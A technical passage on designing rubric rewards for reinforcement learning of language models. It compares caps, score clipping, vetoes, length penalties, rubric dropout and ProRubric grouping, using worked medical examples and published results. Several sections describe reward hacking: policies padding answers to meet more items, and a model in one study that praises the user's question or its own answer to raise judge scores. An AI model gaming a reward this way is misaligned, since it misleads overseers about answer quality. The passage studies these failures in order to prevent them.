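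A cap also counts all facts equally. With a cap of 5, an answer could list three steps for home treatment and two points about recovery, leave out every sign of a fracture, and still get full credit for facts. If it also met the quality items, it would score 8/8 and beat the short answer. The designer can avoid this by keeping essential facts outside the cap, or by capping each topic separately.

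A cap also helps in GRPO training. If fact credit is capped at five facts and every answer in a group contains at least five, their fact credit is identical and cancels out, so the policy learns only from the quality items. But a sixth fact doesn't lower the score, so training doesn't push a policy that already writes long answers to shorten them unless the extra text makes it fail a quality item.

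### Diminishing returns

A smoother version pays less for each additional fact. If the first fact is worth 1 point and each later one is worth a fraction $\rho$ of the one before, $n$ facts earn

$$f(n)=\frac{1-\rho^n}{1-\rho}.$$

With $\rho=0.8$, facts can never earn more than 5 points in total, the same ceiling as the cap. Four facts earn 2.95 points and nine earn 4.33. The short answer gets 5.95 points in all and the exhaustive one 4.33. The short answer stays ahead as long as $\rho$ is below about 0.92.

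This avoids a sudden cut-off but has a weakness under GRPO, which standardises scores within each group of answers. Suppose the answers in a group meet the same quality items and differ only in whether they include a ninth fact. That fact adds only 0.17 points, but after standardisation the answers that include it get the same advantage as if it added a full point. A hard cap is cruder, but it is probably better for this kind of training because it leaves no difference to magnify.

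Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, use saturating scores of this general kind. Their rubrics have a few broad dimensions, each with several score levels, and credit within a dimension flattens beyond a threshold. They want the policy to improve on all dimensions instead of perfecting one. They don't give the curve or the threshold value.

Their trained model, based on Qwen3-30B-A3B, gained an average of 5.2 points across seven benchmarks of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following. The system also used vetoes, filtered data and training in stages, so we can't tell from this gain whether saturation helped.

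### Clipping the judge's scores

Fan and colleagues limit something different, namely how far a single verdict can move the total. Their judge returns a number instead of a yes or no:

$$D=\log P(\text{yes})-\log P(\text{no})$$

A score of 5 means that the judge assigns "yes" about 150 times the probability of "no". The judge's confidence varies between items, so one extreme score can outweigh several ordinary ones even when all the weights are equal.

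Dual-Center Clipping pools the scores on every item from all the answers to one prompt. It splits them into a low and a high cluster, choosing the split that keeps scores closest to the median of their own cluster. It then raises any score below the low median to that median, lowers any score above the high median to that median, and averages as usual.

Here is a small made-up case with two answers and three items:

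| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A, before clipping | 5 | 5 | −4 | 6 |
| Answer B, before clipping | −3 | −3 | 14 | 8 |
| Answer A, after clipping | 5 | 5 | −3 | 7 |
| Answer B, after clipping | −3 | −3 | 5 | −1 |

Answer A meets two items and B only one, but B leads before clipping because the judge's confidence on item 3 is so high. Clipping to the range between the two medians, −3 to 5, puts A ahead.

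Clipping raised the share of answer groups in the right order by 0.5 to 5.1 percentage points over the raw scores, across two judges and two datasets. Changing the judge from Mistral-7B to the stronger Qwen3.6-27B, without clipping, raised that share by 9.6 points on one dataset and 22.1 on the other. Most of the benefit of clipping seems to come from the upper limit, since clipping only from above put 1,004 of 1,964 groups in the right order, compared with 1,007 for clipping at both ends.

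The training results look more impressive. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B three times per method on writing prompts with 31 or 32 items each. On WritingBench, where a separate model grades the writing, the average score rose from 43.3 before training to 45.8 with raw scores, 48.5 with the judge's summed probabilities of "yes", and 52.2 with clipped scores. But the comparison leaves out plain yes-or-no verdicts, which most rubric training uses and which contain no extreme scores to clip. Writing is also the domain where training on summed items does the least harm.

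The larger problem for the tilt toward exhaustive answers is that the method still defines the "right order" by the number of items met. With an ideal judge, the clipped score reproduces that count exactly, so it would put the exhaustive ankle answer first. Clipping makes the sum more accurate, but it could even remove an advantage that a quality item had because the judge was unusually sure about it.

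### Why a deduction can be bought back

A penalty item for padding, irrelevance or error subtracts a fixed number of points. In the uncapped ankle rubric, the exhaustive answer leads by two points, so a three-point deduction for padding would put it one point behind. If the rubric listed three more facts and the exhaustive answer included them, it would lead again. Padding still raises the score whenever it adds more points than the penalty subtracts.

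The deductions in existing rubrics are often small. Gunjal and colleagues tell the model that writes their rubrics to add an item about conciseness if brevity matters, but to label it optional. In their training runs, important items carry more than twice the weight of optional ones, so an answer gains more from adding one important fact than it loses by failing the conciseness item. The same instructions define pitfalls as common mistakes or omissions, so some of the weight on pitfalls encourages longer answers.

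A veto sets the whole score to zero, so an answer can't make up the loss by earning points on other items. Huang and colleagues added one after their model found shortcuts to high rewards in early training runs. In answers with abnormally high scores, they found two habits, praising the user's question in the first sentence and praising the answer itself, for example as well structured and comprehensive. In later training, any answer with either habit scored zero. They report that this prevented sudden jumps in reward and allowed longer training, but they give no figures for the veto alone.

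That veto applies only to statements that the answer is comprehensive. An answer with 10,000 characters of padding can still pass if it contains no such statement.

The failure clauses in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* are a compromise, because each applies to only one of a rubric's two to five groups. An answer that triggers a clause cannot regain the cancelled points within that group, but it can still earn points in the others. With four equally weighted groups, an answer that delays urgent care could therefore still score 0.75.

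*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* instead uses a hierarchical score that puts essential items ahead of additional ones. It combines this with several other changes, so its overall improvement doesn't show how well the ordering works by itself.

### What a wrong veto costs

Judges make mistakes, and a mistaken veto is expensive. Suppose all eight answers in a group deserve 0.80 except one, which is slightly better and deserves 0.85. GRPO gives the better answer an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others −0.38, a gap of about 3.0. Now suppose the judge wrongly vetoes one of the ordinary answers:

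| | Vetoed answer | Ordinary answers | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage without the veto | −0.38 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| Advantage with the veto | −2.64 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

Training now strongly discourages a good answer. The model also learns much less from the better answer, because that answer's lead over the ordinary ones shrinks from 3.0 to 0.19. If the judge wrongly vetoes 5% of answers, independently of one another, about a third of groups of eight will contain at least one wrong veto.

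An error rate of 5% may be optimistic for judgements such as whether an answer stays within its scope. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a stronger judge considered about half of the sampled failures on a broad item of that kind unwarranted. Self-praise is easier to detect, but a simple rule can still wrongly penalise an honest reply that begins "This is a good question" when the user has asked whether a question is suitable for a job interview.

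Vetoes are best kept for faults that are serious and easy to verify, such as a dangerous dose. Padding seems a poor candidate because it is a matter of degree. One unnecessary paragraph shouldn't cause an otherwise excellent answer to fail, and judges would find it hard to apply a threshold for padding consistently.

### Writing penalties from the policy's own answers

Rubric writers struggle to foresee faults, but they can look for them in the answers written by the model being trained. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) automates this search for a model that answers questions about recordings. At each training step, a judge model compares eight attempts at the same question and proposes new rubric items, including negative ones for recurring faults. An attempt earns a negative item's credit by avoiding the fault.

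The method then discards any item on which all eight attempts get the same verdict. An item against padding can therefore help only if the policy sometimes writes a concise attempt, because the item is discarded when every attempt is padded.

### Dropping items at random

*Rubric Dropout* randomly drops roughly 30% or 50% of the rubric items at each training step, always keeping at least three. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same items so that their scores stay comparable, then draws a new selection the next time the prompt appears. A shortcut that satisfies one item therefore earns credit only some of the time.

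The paper tests this by grading answers with both the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on benchmarks not used in training. The table gives the stronger judge's average scores late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

| Model | Medicine: none / 30% / 50% dropped | Science: none / 30% / 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2 / 29.2 / 30.1 | 50.4 / 56.8 / 57.4 |
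| Qwen3-4B | 23.2 / 23.9 / 26.2 | 41.6 / 47.0 / 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.3 / 18.0 / 16.3 | 34.4 / 36.8 / 37.8 |

Dropout helps in most cases, but mainly by slowing the decline in scores. The 8B science model's score peaked near step 200 and then fell by 21.5 points without dropout, and by 16.4 with half the items dropped. In medicine, the best score at any point in training was 31.2 without dropout and 31.5 with half the items dropped. A developer who can check scores regularly with the stronger judge might get much the same result by stopping training early.

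The training judge also still credited many items that the stronger judge rejected. For the 8B medical model, the share was 40.4% without dropout and 37.2% with half the items dropped. In science it fell more, from 37.3% to 29.5%.

Dropping items at random doesn't change the rubric's average balance. If nine of twelve items are facts, then on average three quarters of the remaining items are facts too. When six of the twelve ankle items are kept at random, the exhaustive answer scores higher than the short one in 63% of selections, ties in 22% and loses in 15%. In 9% of selections, no quality item remains. The science benchmark, ResearchQA, also measures completeness, so the largest gains in the table are weak evidence that the answers were judged better.

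A variant called Block Dropout handles items that repeat one another. Three items in the bicarbonate rubric concern the same calculation. If each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time, and otherwise the calculation still earns points. Block Dropout groups items with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so all three disappear together 50% of the time. The paper reports that this further improved the stronger judge's scores at the same dropout rate. On the medical prompts, the reweighting method POW3R, used in place of dropout, scored below the ordinary reward.

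### Charging for length

Yu and colleagues also add a length penalty to their reward. They expected the rubric to encourage longer reasoning and worried that the additional text would be circular or invented. The length term is

$$R^{\text{over}}=1-\frac{|o|}{L},$$

where $|o|$ is the number of tokens in the model's reasoning and $L$ a reference length. The full reward is

$$R=R^{\text{out}}+\gamma R^{\text{rub}}+\delta R^{\text{over}}.$$

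The first term rewards a correct final answer in the required format, and the second is the rubric score. The settings $\gamma$ and $\delta$ control how much the rubric and length matter.

With this reward, reasoning length stabilized rather than collapsing or growing without limit. The correct-answer term probably helps prevent collapse, since a model that stops reasoning will get more questions wrong. Open-ended advice usually has no correct answer to check against. The penalty also applies to the reasoning rather than the answer, and the benchmarks measure accuracy, so the study doesn't test whether people prefer shorter answers.

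Each additional token lowers the score by $\delta/L$. Suppose this penalty is 0.1 per 100 tokens, with $\gamma=1$, for the answers scored with the ankle rubric. The exhaustive answer leads by 2/12, or about 0.17, before the penalty, so it loses if it is more than 167 tokens longer. That is about 125 English words, and the exhaustive answer has several extra paragraphs, so the short answer would probably win.

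Training is more complicated because the policy can choose which text to cut. A sentence of 25 tokens now costs 0.025, so it pays only if it has at least a 30% chance of meeting a one-point item. This gets rid of wild guesses, which is a real improvement over the plain sum. But the policy keeps whatever earns the most points per token:

| Text | Tokens | Items met | Rubric gain | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
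| An explanation of why the user needs an X-ray today | 60 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.023 |
| Three brief reminders about home treatment | 60 | 3 | 0.250 | 0.190 |

A length penalty discourages text whether or not the user needs it. To shorten its answer, a policy would drop the explanation first, although the user may need it most. It could even compress the answer into a dense list of facts that is harder to follow.

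A fixed limit has the same problem, and halving the maximum length in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* barely improved appropriateness. A limit could still help by training the policy to put its recommendation earlier, since an answer that leaves the recommendation until near the end may be cut off before reaching it and lose credit for that rubric item.

Sometimes the rubric items themselves favour shorter answers, so no length penalty is needed. *Autorubric* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B on prompts with detailed instructions, each with about seven expert-written items. On 81 validation prompts, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 while the average answer shrank by a third, from 1,097 to 733 tokens. The developers used the same 81 prompts to choose the best version of the model, so the gain in score may be slightly overstated. The answers may have become shorter because unrequested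 text can easily break an instruction.

### An older rule with a length allowance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology faced a similar problem in 2003, when its Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) tested systems on definition questions such as "Who is Aaron Copland?" Human assessors listed the facts a good answer could contain and marked some as vital. Systems could have scored well by returning huge amounts of text, so the organisers gave each answer a length allowance that depended on the facts it contained.

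Let $R$ be the number of vital facts on the list, $r$ the number of those the answer returns, $a$ the number of other listed facts it returns, and $\ell$ its length in characters, not counting spaces. Then

$$\text{recall}=\frac{r}{R},\qquad \text{precision}=\min\!\left(1,\frac{100(r+a)}{\ell}\right).$$

Each listed fact gives the answer 100 free characters. Beyond that allowance, precision falls. The final score combines the two but gives recall much more weight:

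$$F=\frac{26\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{25\times\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

This rule has a feature that most modern rubrics lack. Facts that aren't vital earn no recall, only space, so they can pay for their own length but can't make up for a missing vital fact. Suppose a list has four vital facts and five others. The last column shows the score if precision and recall counted equally:

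| Answer | Length | Precision | Recall | TREC score | Equal weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four vital facts | 600 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| All nine facts | 3,000 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| Three vital facts | 300 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

The TREC score ranks the most sensible answer first, but the 3,000-character answer comes close behind and easily beats a concise answer that misses one vital fact. If recall and precision are weighted equally, the concise answer beats the longer one despite the omission. As with a cap, the result depends on a number someone has to choose, in this case the weight given to recall.

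If the rule were used as a training reward, a policy could also state a minor fact in 40 characters and fill the other 60 with padding without lowering its score. Putting the most important fact first would not raise the score either, because order doesn't affect it.

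## Does merging overlapping items help?

Removing duplicate items probably does little by itself, because an exhaustive answer can win on items that don't overlap. Grouping items helps more, provided an answer has to meet the group as a whole to earn its points. Even then, small models trained on grouped items write very long answers.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closest to testing the removal of duplicates directly. It reweighted its rubrics, giving zero weight to duplicate items, which made up 11.3% of the items in the medical rubrics. It also gave zero weight to formatting items, tripled the weight of critical ones and turned items that asked for needless tests into small penalties. The reweighting did not improve appropriateness. Because the paper made all these changes at once, the result can't isolate the effect of duplicates, but a large benefit from removing them would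 probably have shown up.

### How to find overlap

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers two tests that a rubric writer can apply by reading the items. In the additional-signal test, you check whether two items give different information about an answer or reward the same property twice. In the remove-one test, you delete an item and see what changes. If only the allocation of points changes, the item was redundant. One of the paper's examples is an essay rubric with 5 points each for clear writing, clarity of prose and writing that is easy to understand, where any two of the three items could be removed.

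In the bicarbonate rubric, the item for showing the steps to 780 mEq before noting the safer dose is a good candidate for removal because other items already check the formula and the dose, though a teacher might want to credit the working separately. The nine facts in the ankle rubric all pass both tests, because removing one of the fracture signs would leave that sign unchecked. Removing redundant items would therefore not change the ankle rubric, and the exhaustive answer would still win by 9 points to 7.

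Aich and colleagues warn against deleting an item only because another one depends on it. For example, they treat compiling and passing tests as separate checks, even though code has to compile before it can pass its tests. They also say that an item is redundant if another fully includes it, and the two rules can conflict. RubricHub's pair "compiles" and "compiles without warnings" looks like full inclusion, but as with compiling and passing tests, the easier item gives partial credit to a program that fails the harder one. The rubric writer has to decide whether that partial credit is worth giving.

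For long rubrics, a program can search for items with similar wording. Aich and colleagues calculate a redundancy score by averaging the text similarity of all item pairs whose similarity is at least 0.8 out of 1. To test the score, they had a language model add disguised paraphrases of half the items in each of 60 expert-written rubrics, about seven per rubric. The score rose, and it didn't change significantly when they introduced any of seven other faults into the items. But the rise was only moderate for so much duplication, and because the score is an average, it doesn't show how many duplicates a rubric contains.

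Wording is an imperfect guide to whether rubric items overlap. "Mentions a scan of the neck" and "mentions a scan of the abdomen" differ by one word but check for different things. "Recommends going to hospital now" and "does not suggest waiting to see how the symptoms develop" share few words, but most answers will meet both or neither.

### Weights based on correlation

The judge's verdicts can reveal overlap that the wording hides. Suppose two equally important items ask for the bicarbonate formula and for the patient's own figures, and a judge marks 100 answers:

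| | Uses the patient's figures | Doesn't use them |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 45 | 5 |
| Doesn't apply it | 5 | 45 |

If the verdicts were independent, each cell would hold 25 answers. Here the correlation is

$$\rho=\frac{0.45\times0.45-0.05\times0.05}{0.25}=0.8.$$

A standard statistical rule weights variables by the inverse of their correlation matrix. For two equally important items with correlation $\rho$, the rule divides each weight by $1+\rho$. If $\rho = 0.8$, each item would count for 0.56 instead of 1, and the pair would count for 1.11. An uncorrelated pair would still count for 2, and a pair that always got the same verdict would count as a single item.

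With $n$ equally correlated items, each weight becomes

$$w=\frac{1}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

In the ankle rubric, suppose the correlation is 0.5 among the nine facts, 0.5 among the three quality items and zero between the two kinds. Each fact is then worth 0.2 points and each quality item 0.5. The short answer scores 2.3 and the exhaustive one 1.8, so the ranking reverses. If the correlation $\rho$ is the same within both kinds, the short answer wins whenever $\rho$ is above 1/7. However many facts the rubric lists, together they can never be worth more than $1/\rho$ points, so the rule works much like a cap.

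Reducing the facts' weight gives a good result for a slightly wrong reason, because the facts correlate without duplicating one another. In another rubric, items for the correct diagnosis and the right treatment might correlate because competent answers include both, and the rule would reduce their weight too. Such shared causes may be more common than duplication, since Yazdani and colleagues found that a single quality explained 73% to 85% of the dependence between items.

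The correlations also need updating as the policy changes. Once every answer contains all nine facts, the verdicts on those facts stop varying, so their correlations can't be calculated.

### What a merged item is worth

Suppose a rubric writer merges the three one-point items on fracture signs into one. If the new item is worth one point, like the others, the fracture signs go from 3 points out of 12 to 1 out of 10. If it is worth three points, their share stays the same and the merger only removes partial credit.

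The choice of weight matters for the ankle answers, as does the choice of what to merge:

| Version of the rubric | Short answer | Exhaustive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve separate items | 7/12 = 0.58 | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| Facts merged in threes, one point each | 4/6 = 0.67 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Facts merged in threes, three points each | 6/12 = 0.50 | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| Each quality item merged with three facts, four points each | 4/12 = 0.33 | 0/12 = 0.00 |

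Merging facts only with other facts, and giving each merged item their summed weight, increases the tilt toward exhaustive answers. The exhaustive answer keeps all its points because it contains every fact, but the short answer loses credit for its one fact about home treatment, so the exhaustive answer's lead grows from two points to three.

The last row puts a quality item in each group, for example by combining the fracture signs with the requirement to open with a clear recommendation. The exhaustive answer now fails every group. The short answer completes only the fracture group and scores 0.33. That is low for a good answer, but it does no harm by itself because GRPO learns from comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

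A writer who groups rubric items by subject will naturally keep factual items separate from stylistic ones. If each group's weight is the sum of its items' weights, exhaustive answers keep most of their advantage.

### How ProRubric groups items

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, which sorts a rubric's items into two to five groups that follow the stages of a task. In triage, these stages are ruling out emergencies, planning tests and deciding where the patient should go. A language model sorts the items once for each prompt, before training, and rewrites each group as a short paragraph.

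This model is instructed to describe what a good answer to the question achieves, in a way the judge can assess only by reading the whole answer, and not to write lists like "mentions A, B, C". Each paragraph ends with a failure clause. A program then checks that every item belongs to exactly one group, but not that the paragraph is correct or still covers all its items. If the model still leaves an item out after retries, the program assigns it to the nearest group by its number in the list, regardless of subject.

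Let $q_i$ be 1 if the answer complies with item $i$, by meeting a positive item or avoiding a penalty, and 0 otherwise. Let $G_k$ be the product of these values over the items in group $k$, and $W_k$ the sum of the items' weights, ignoring minus signs. With $K$ groups, the score is

$$R=\frac{W_1G_1+W_2G_2+\dots+W_KG_K}{W_1+W_2+\dots+W_K}.$$

A single 0 makes the product 0, so the answer earns the group's points only if it complies with every item. In practice, the judge reads the paragraph and returns one verdict for the whole group, so no program multiplies separate verdicts.

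The product changes which items are worth improving. If the policy complies with each item independently, with probability $p_i$, the expected score rises with $p_i$ at the rate

$$\frac{W_k}{W_1+W_2+\dots+W_K}\times\frac{P_k}{p_i},$$

where $P_k$ is the probability of completing group $k$, so $P_k/p_i$ is the chance of complying with all the other items in the group.

Suppose an ankle group contains three facts and the clear recommendation, and is worth 4 of the 12 points. If the policy includes each fact 90% of the time but opens with the recommendation only 20% of the time, raising the recommendation's rate by one percentage point adds 0.24 points out of 100 to the expected score, while raising a fact's rate by the same amount adds 0.05. Under the plain sum, either would add 0.08. Grouping therefore gives the policy the most reward for improving on the item it misses most often.

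But grouping the triage decision with another item may give the policy fewer chances to learn it. If 2% of answers get the triage decision right, 30% include the reminder to drink water, and the two occur independently, only 0.6% of answers complete a group containing both. The chance that at least one of eight answers does so is about 5%, compared with about 15% for the triage decision alone.

### The car-accident rubric in four groups

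ProRubric turned the 32 items for the person with neck and abdominal pain into these groups:

| Group | Points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises a possible emergency | 59 | 25% |
| Explains the possible causes | 118 | 51% |
| Describes the expected examination and tests | 36 | 15% |
| Communicates accessibly | 20 | 9% |

Because each group's weight is the sum of its original items' weights, the number of original items still determines how much the group counts. Naming the possible causes is worth twice as much as telling the person to get urgent care. Accessible communication is a separate group, so an answer that fails it but meets the other three still scores 213 out of 233, or 91%. ProRubric's own example resembles the arrangement that failed for the ankle in this respect.

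Grouping items does increase the penalty for a serious omission. Aich and colleagues had five simulated experts decide which items in the 60 expert-written rubrics were essential. They found that an answer could miss one essential item and still keep as much as 95% of the points, on average. In the car-accident rubric, an answer that leaves out the urgent warning signs would keep 96% under the plain sum. If that item belongs to the emergency group, the same answer would keep at most 75% under ProRubric.

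### What training with ProRubric achieves

ProRubric raised appropriateness in medicine at both model sizes, but neither model got back to its level before training:

| Qwen3 model | Untrained | Trained on the sum | Trained with ProRubric | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 54.1 | 26.0 | 36.8 | 38% |
| 8B | 62.5 | 29.5 | 45.8 | 49% |

At 4B, ProRubric led in each of the three training runs, by 7.7 to 15.5 points. Its coverage was also higher, at 35.0 against 32.1 for the sum. Its average lead across seven benchmarks in four domains was 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 2.4). On the MedQA exam, it scored 65.1, almost the same as the untrained model's 65.2, whereas the score fell slightly after training on the sum.

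The results in other domains also favour ProRubric. The table shows how the score on the four general questions about focus and fit changed from the untrained 4B model:

| Domain | Trained on the sum | Trained with ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

The case for rewriting items as well as grouping them is clearest in science, where ProRubric gained 7.5 points over the original sum. Rewriting each item separately in the style of ProRubric's paragraphs gained only about 2 points. Grouping the items in their original wording gained at most 3.2, as did holistic scoring. ProRubric's advantage therefore seems to come from combining related requirements into a description that the judge can apply as a whole.

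In medicine, holistic scoring does about as well as ProRubric. With the 8B model, it scored 47.6 and ProRubric scored 45.8. A developer who needs only a medical model could skip the grouping and have the judge give a single score, though it would be harder to see where an answer lost points.

The judges disagree about whether ProRubric's medical answers are better than the untrained model's. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the ProRubric model in 132 of 300 pairs and the untrained model in 64, with no clear winner in the rest. GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the untrained model in 162 and the ProRubric model in 40. DeepSeek also wrote the group descriptions, so it may be biased in their favour. However, in a single run where a different model wrote them, appropriateness changed by less than two points.

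### Why the answers are still long

In medicine, answers from the 4B ProRubric model averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 11,700 after training on the sum and 3,000 before training. All these runs also deducted points for answers longer than 4,096 tokens, but 9,800 characters of English is probably well under that limit.

Extra material can still complete another group, and ProRubric does not penalize relevant detail in a group that the answer has already completed. The ProRubric model answered "My baby has a fever" in 5,277 characters, about half as many as the model trained on the sum used, and met both physician items.

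Grouping seems to slow the damage more than prevent it. In the repeated training runs, appropriateness after 50 steps was still 50.3 with ProRubric but had already dropped to 35.9 with the sum. By step 300, it had dropped to 35.3 with ProRubric too. A developer using ProRubric would therefore have more time to notice the decline and stop training.

### One group, several groups or partial credit

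If the remaining problem is that high scores in some groups offset low scores in others, using a single group should remove it. The researchers tried this by rewriting the whole medical rubric as one description with one verdict. Appropriateness was 36.9, the same as with several groups, and coverage was slightly lower at 33.5.

Merging all rubric items into a single group gives GRPO very little to learn from. In 63% to 66% of cases, all eight answers to a prompt got the same reward, so the rubric score provided no training signal. This can easily happen when one verdict covers the whole rubric. If each answer had a 5% chance of meeting every item, all eight would fail 66% of the time.

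In another version, the judge scored each ProRubric group from 0 to 3 instead of passing or failing it, which gives more varied rewards. Appropriateness was 36.3 and coverage 35.1, almost identical to the results with pass-or-fail verdicts. This counts against the view that grouping works because one missing item cancels all the others. The researchers accept that requiring every item in a group isn't clearly better, and point instead to the fact that no item earns points on its own in either version.

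### Prerequisites instead of groups

In its review of related work, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a different method by Lv and colleagues (2026). They observe that adding up item scores can give credit for an item when the answer has missed something the item depends on, which they call false credit propagation. Their method records these dependencies in a graph and uses it to suppress the undeserved credit.

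In the bicarbonate rubric, for example, an answer might explain why a partial correction is safer but still recommend the full 780 mEq. Under the plain sum, it earns 4 points for the explanation. A graph could make those points depend on recommending about 150 mEq, so this answer would get none of them.

A dependency works in one direction, unlike membership of a group. Under the graph, an answer that recommends 150 mEq without explaining why would keep its 5 points for the dose, but it would lose them if the dose and the explanation formed a group. The graph seems fairer to a brief, correct answer, but someone has to identify the dependencies for every rubric. ProRubric doesn't need them.

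A graph is also less effective against padding. Advice on recovering from a sprain is equally true whether the X-ray recommendation comes at the beginning or the end, so nobody annotating the ankle rubric would make that advice depend on the recommendation's position. The exhaustive answer would therefore keep all nine points.

### Judges and half-met items

Grouping makes the judge's task harder, because every group is a compound item. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 wrongly credited cases, and 36.0% of them were compound items that the answer met only in part. Most of these items joined separate requirements, while lists with too few entries made up only 3.1% of all cases.

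The share was nearly the same for the weak and strong judges, so a stronger judge doesn't seem to have a special advantage with compound items. Mahmoud and colleagues don't report how many of the items were compound, so the 36.0% can't be read as the rate at which judges get such items wrong.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the untrained model's medical answers so that they partly met one more item. A strict judge should give no credit for this. The reward rose by 3.3 points out of 100 under ProRubric, 2.2 under the sum and 1.1 when the groups kept the items' original wording. A simple paraphrase added about 1 point, so the judge seems to have given the least credit for partly met items when it could see the separate requirements. These differences are small, though, and some may be noise.

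A lenient judge doesn't cancel the benefit of grouping. Suppose a group has $m$ equally weighted items and an answer misses one. The plain sum gives it $(m-1)/m$ of the points. If the judge wrongly passes the group with probability $e$, the answer gets a share $e$ on average, so grouping still pays less for the incomplete answer as long as

$$e<\frac{m-1}{m}.$$

For a group of four, the judge would have to be wrong 75% of the time before grouping lost its advantage.

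The bigger drawback of merging is that each grading mistake changes the score more. One wrong verdict on the possible causes of the car-accident patient's pain changes the score by 51 points out of 100, while under the plain sum, a wrong verdict on the 10-point item for urgent warning signs changes it by about 4.

Aich and colleagues classify bundled items as a fault for a related reason, since graders can't give partial credit for them consistently. They make an exception for items that define several levels of credit. ProRubric's 0-to-3 version comes closer to meeting that condition and was about as effective as the strict version, so it may be safer when the judge is unreliable.

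### Writing fewer items in the first place

A developer can also train the model that writes the rubrics to produce shorter ones. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Arrow*, do this with pairs of answers for which the data records the preferred one. The rubric writer's reward is

$$R=\mathbb{1}[\text{the preferred answer scores higher}]-\lambda\,\Omega(r),$$

where $\Omega(r)$ is a penalty for unnecessary length or repetition in the rubric $r$, and $\lambda$ controls its strength. A rubric earns the most when it is short and still leads the judge to the preferred answer.

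With the penalty, the better answer scored higher 73.1% of the time on average across ten benchmarks, compared with 72.3% without it. Accuracy fell slightly on three of the ten, although Jiang and colleagues describe the benefit as consistent. The largest improvement, from 75.6% to 79.2%, was on a set of difficult chat comparisons. Shorter rubrics therefore help slightly in identifying preferred answers, which is closer to what readers want than the number of items met.

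A policy trained with these rubrics also seems to rely less on length. On AlpacaEval, which compares a policy's answers with another model's, it won 50.9% of the time, or 49.3% after an adjustment for length. A policy trained with an earlier version of the system, before the rubric writer and judge had learned from preferences, won 51.4% of the time, or 44.9% after the adjustment. Jiang and colleagues didn't train a policy with only the rubric penalty removed, so shorter rubrics may not be the reason for the difference.

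An example from Jiang and colleagues shows that adding quality items to a rubric doesn't guarantee better judgement, because several easy items can outweigh an important one. A user asks about the difference between birding and bird watching. A competing system writes a rubric with items for conciseness, clear organisation and a neutral tone, and an inaccurate answer wins by meeting most of them, although the judge separately marks it as inaccurate. Jiang and colleagues' system writes a shorter rubric that concentrates on whether the answer addresses the question accurately, and the better answer wins.

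Rewarding short rubrics may encourage rubric writers to pack several requirements into each item. Aich and colleagues found that merging pairs of items strongly raised the average relevance of a rubric's items to the task, even though the merged items were harder to grade. A generator trained to increase average relevance would learn to merge items, so developers should also monitor how many requirements each item contains.

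Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, keep items narrow but ask for little overlap between them. They also favour items that distinguish between good answers over ones that any superficial attempt would meet. Their judge can give half credit when an answer meets only part of an item.

They add a separate holistic rating to the item score. When a prompt has no requirements that a program can check, the reward is

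$$R=\frac{s_r+\alpha s_g}{1+\alpha},$$

where $s_r$ is the rubric score, $s_g$ the holistic rating and $\alpha$ the weight of the rating. With $\alpha=1$, the rating supplies half of the reward whether the rubric has five items or fifty, so a longer list of facts can't reduce its share.

Training with this reward raised Qwen3-4B's average on five benchmarks of writing, chat and instruction following from 51.4 to 60.1. That gain comes from the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the low-overlap items contributed. Weng and colleagues gradually reduce $\alpha$ during training, so the summed items regain influence as the policy gets better at meeting them. Keeping $\alpha$ constant would probably guard better against exhaustive answers.
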